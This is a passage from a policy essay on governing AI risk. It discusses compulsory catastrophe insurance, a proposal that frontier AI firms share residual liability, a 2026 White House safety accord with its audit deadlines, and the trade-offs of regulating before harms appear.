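Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement that lets AI companies buy limited cover from anyone. Trout's narrower proposal would make a few major developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would cover them all. It would have no competitor to undercut it, and it could pay for safety research that benefits every member. Trout would ban pure captives, insurers that a company owns and uses to cover only itself.

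The hardest problem with requiring insurance is setting the premiums. An insurer with no past catastrophes to study would have to rely on evaluations of each company's models and precautions. If it charged every company the same premium, the requirement would raise money for victims without rewarding companies for being careful. A mutual insurer owned by the developers might also prefer to keep premiums low.

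### Making rivals share the bill

Developers would have a stronger reason to demand strict premiums if they had to pay for each other's disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a company causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other leading AI companies should cover the rest. The proposal is based on the American system in which insurers help pay the claims owed by an insurer that fails.

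Suppose a company worth $100 billion causes $500 billion of damage. Under the proposal, it would pay everything it had, and its competitors would divide the remaining $400 billion according to the risk each poses. A competitor responsible for a quarter of their combined risk would owe $100 billion. Competitors would therefore have a reason to check on one another before any harm occurred and to share safety tools. Friedman suggests that the companies might form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

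Companies might take more risks if their rivals have to pay. Requiring the responsible company to use up its own money first should prevent most of this, because its owners would still lose everything. Friedman thinks there could be exceptions. For example, if the company was close to a breakthrough in safety, the others might lend it the money. He also points out that the public already bears the excess cost when a company goes bankrupt, and that rivals are in a better position to object than the public is.

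How well this works depends on the measure of risk. Friedman suggests a formula that includes computing power, model size and AI revenue. Those are easy to check, but they mainly measure how big a company is. A careful company would owe as much as a careless one of the same size unless the formula also counted precautions.

Payment would still be due only after the catastrophe, so the proposal alone would increase the eventual cost but not bring it forward, as premiums paid to a mutual would. The total could also be more than the whole industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, more than eleven times Anthropic's market value at the end of November.

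### Rules that apply before any harm

If a rule requires testing before release, a company must pay for the tests before it can sell, so it can't discount the cost as if it were thirty years away. Drug companies already work under such a rule.

The leading American AI companies have so far only made promises. In September 2026 six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced dates for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

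| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to check how safe its models are |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping its promises |

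The auditors have no set deadline for finishing. The companies also face no set penalty for missing a date, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the agreement binding. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells such assessments, so it could gain from stricter standards, but the question is fair when each company chooses its own auditor.

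The controls mainly address sudden misbehaviour. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could confirm that a company had met this standard without checking whether its product made users less skilled over several years.

### The case against acting early

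Early rules can also harm people by keeping useful products from them. Suppose the AI dosing system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a regulator holds it back for three years to study its effect on kidneys. The delay leads to 3,000 deaths. If the system does damage kidneys, releasing it without the study would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed. On these figures, waiting saves lives on average only if the chance of kidney damage is above 60%.

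The first evidence of a slow harm is often weak. If a regulator had banned AI from colonoscopies after the Polish study, inexperienced doctors would have lost access to it. In the later Norwegian trial, AI helped such doctors without any significant lasting loss of skill.

Weil argues that the American combination of detailed safety rules and capped liability almost entirely stifled nuclear power, although it has proved much safer than coal or gas. He thinks such rules would work even less well for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems safe and regulators know less about them than developers do. Making companies pay for harm would slow them down only when the expected damages approached the benefits. But this assumes that the company and its customers receive most of the benefits. If a product also helped many people who never paid for it, such as patients who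 gained from a scientific discovery, full liability could stop it even though it did more good than harm.

Strict rules don't always work, either. Europe requires more evidence than the United States does before companies can sell a chemical, but Shapira and Zingales report that Europe has not effectively regulated chemicals related to PFOA. Regulators need a lot of evidence to classify a chemical as persistent, and industry lobbying has weakened proposed restrictions.

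Waiting makes a product harder to change, because people come to depend on it. Trout describes AI as a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in 1980. The dilemma is that a government can easily change a technology early on, before it knows what harm the technology will do, but has difficulty changing it by the time the harm is known.

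Shapira and Zingales would be strictest with substances that never break down, since a mistake with those is permanent. Rules for AI could also depend on whether the harm can be reversed. A company can replace a faulty model within a day, but a child can't easily repeat ten years of school, and nobody can undo a catastrophe. Stricter rules make more sense for AI that could harm a child's education or cause a catastrophe than for a chatbot that gives poor travel advice.

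The objection to acting early is also much stronger against bans than against measurement. In the dosing example, the regulator could allow the system on condition that patients have yearly blood tests. The system would start saving lives at once, and doctors might discover hidden kidney damage after one or two years instead of eight. Keeping logs and testing pupils without AI would likewise be a small burden compared with withdrawing a useful product.

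### Matching the instruments to the harms

| Instrument | Latent harm | Cumulative harm | Unprecedented catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rewards | Useful if staff already have evidence | Weak, because there is rarely a penalty to share | Useful if hiding a danger is itself an offence |
| Court-ordered research and monitoring | Strong, but only after someone sues | Possible if courts accept lost skills as an injury | Little use |
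| Incident reporting | Weak until injuries appear | Weak, because there is no single incident | Useful if near misses occur |
| Outside evaluators | Weak unless they also study users | Weak unless they also study users | Useful if they can publish enough evidence |
| Compound prejudgment interest | Reduces the reward for stalling | No effect without a claim | Little use if the company can't pay |
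| Bonds | Secure some money for victims | No effect without a claim | Limited to the size of the bond |
| Delayed executive pay | Works only if harm appears before the pay is released | Weak unless the company measures the harm | Some use if near misses also cancel pay |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Little use | Little use | Strong only if near misses are common and informative |
| Compulsory insurance | Strong if it covers late claims | Little use without claims to pay | Useful if the insurer can recognise careful companies |
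| Shared residual liability | Little use unless the damage is catastrophic | Little use | Useful if the other companies can pay and can monitor each other |
| Testing and audits before or during use | Limited by the length of the test | Useful if tests measure people without AI over many months | Useful if a bad result can stop a release |
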